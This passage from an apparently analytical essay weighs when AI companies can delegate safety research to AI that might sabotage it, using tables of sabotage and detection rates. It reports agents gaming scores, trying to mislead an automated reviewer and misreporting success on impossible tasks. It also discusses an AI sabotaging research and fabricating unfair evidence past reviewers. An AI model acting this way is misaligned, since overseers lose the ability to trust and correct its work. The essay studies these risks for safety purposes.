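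The dangerous output would be a method that scores well but harms the model in a way that no benchmark measures. The experiment contains a harmless example of how this could happen. The winning methods lowered the models' measured ability to follow instructions for all ten behaviors, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because, with 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

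A monitor confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% is close to the example program's sabotage rate, but it counts attempts to get higher scores rather than sabotage, and it excludes any that the monitor missed.

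In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the released model. This work resembles one round of the process in which each model helps make the next one safe, so h would be larger than for a fix to a small open model.

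### Can people evaluate the rest like ordinary science?

Carlsmith's distinction between experimental and conceptual research is part of a longer scale of how hard work is to evaluate. Tasks with a number to improve, such as a benchmark score, are at the easy end. In experimental work, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by its further predictions and sometimes check the mathematics. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences.

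Conceptual work, such as identifying new threats and assembling the case that a model is safe, is among the hardest to judge, and the possibility of sabotage makes it harder. A reviewer usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and can rely on that when the work itself is hard to judge. If the researcher may be a saboteur, all the assurance has to come from checking the finished work. Carlsmith regards using an AI that might be a saboteur as very dangerous. If a company did it at all, he would want it to choose research that people can check robustly, and to use the results to rule out scheming as soon as possible.

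Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the easy tasks stay separate from the hard ones. They call a task *crisp* if experts can agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and *fuzzy* if they can't. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. A crisp task can contain many fuzzy choices, and some agents already misreport their work on crisp tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, reported success in 29% of samples on coding tasks that are impossible to complete.

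Chen and colleagues answer that in their experiment an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. The score is objective, but people chose the benchmarks, and somebody still has to judge what a better score implies about a model in real use. The experiment moves this fuzzy judgment to before and after the AI's work, where people can do it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to dangers that have no benchmark.

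The essay *Automation collapse* turns this into a general objection. Suppose an AI invents a new way of making models safe, and people judge it only by experiments on the resulting models. They then need an argument that an unsafe model would fail those experiments, which means arguing that d is high. The experiments can't establish this by themselves. According to the essay, people have to make that argument as carefully as they would for a safety method they had designed, so automation saves them less of the difficult work than it seems to. If they have a convincing argument, they should ask whether it would also support a simpler, less automated method, which might work with weaker, more trustworthy models.

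Alternatively, people can check the AI's reasoning as well as its results. According to the essay, this is a real option but a demanding one. An AI could produce misleading evidence against a safe model by contriving a situation in which the model behaves badly. Reviewers would need to know in detail how the AI had constructed the evidence to recognize that it was unfair. Checking the reasoning may therefore raise f unless the reviewers are very good.

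These positions overlap, because Carlsmith also counts the final safety argument as partly conceptual. They differ mainly on how much of the important work is testable. The table uses illustrative values of h to show how the break-even rate could differ between tasks at the example program's rates.

| Task | Harm, h | Detection needed | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many candidate fixes | 10v | None | Benchmark score |
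| Experiment that another team can repeat | 100v | 60% | Review, reruns and tests of its predictions |
| Benchmark or tool behind many results | 1,000v | 96% | Independent versions and detailed inspection |
| Judgment that all the evidence supports release | 10,000v | 99.6% | Expert argument |

Further down the table, the required detection rate rises and the means of checking get weaker. A company could reasonably delegate the work in the first row today and leave the judgment in the last row to people, even if the same AI is equally capable of both. People's judgment can be wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, but it doesn't depend on the honesty of the AI whose work is in question.

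### Inputs that nobody can estimate yet

The break-even rate is very sensitive to s. In the table, e and f have the same values as in the example program, and checking is assumed to use no resources.

| Sabotage rate | Highest h at which no detection is needed | Detection needed at h = 100v | Detection needed at h = 1,000v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 809v | None | 19% |
| 1% | 80v | 20% | 92% |
| 2% | 40v | 60% | 96% |
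| 4% | 19v | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 7v | 93% | 99% |

On the less favorable assumptions used earlier, UK AISI's clean tests are compatible with any sabotage rate up to about 4%. At h = 100v, the break-even detection rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 81%. Delegation would be much easier to justify if there were enough clean trials to rule out sabotage rates above 0.1%.

The honest error rate, e, matters less in this formula, as long as mistakes do no harm. Increasing e from 10% to 31% raises the break-even detection rate at h = 100v from 60% to 70%.

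Nobody has measured d for sabotage in a company's routine review, let alone for each kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, or on finished research problems whose answers the AI has not seen. Non-experts could then review the work with different kinds of assistance, and the known answers would show how many errors they missed. The results would be most useful for experiments and least useful for judgments on which experts disagree.

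The ratio of h to v is probably the hardest input to estimate. The harm depends on how likely a wrong release is to end in disaster and how bad the disaster would be, while the value depends on decisions that the research has yet to inform. When h is large, each tenfold increase in h divides the share of sabotage that reviewers can miss at break-even by ten. If reasonable people at a company disagree about h by a factor of 100, they may therefore disagree about whether to delegate even if they agree on every other number.

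The outcome without delegation is also uncertain, but the company partly controls it. Promising to hold a model back until people have finished their own research lowers P0, so the company should be willing to risk less sabotage. Holding the model back prevents less harm if a competitor would release a similar one in the meantime.

Some choices don't depend on how these disputes are settled. If sabotage of a task would do less than 7v of harm, delegating it is worthwhile at any sabotage rate up to 10%, even if reviewers catch nothing. For a decision with H = 100,000v, delegating to an AI that targets the 12 decisive results is worthwhile only if the detection rate is above 99.8%, which is higher than any measured here for people or AI.
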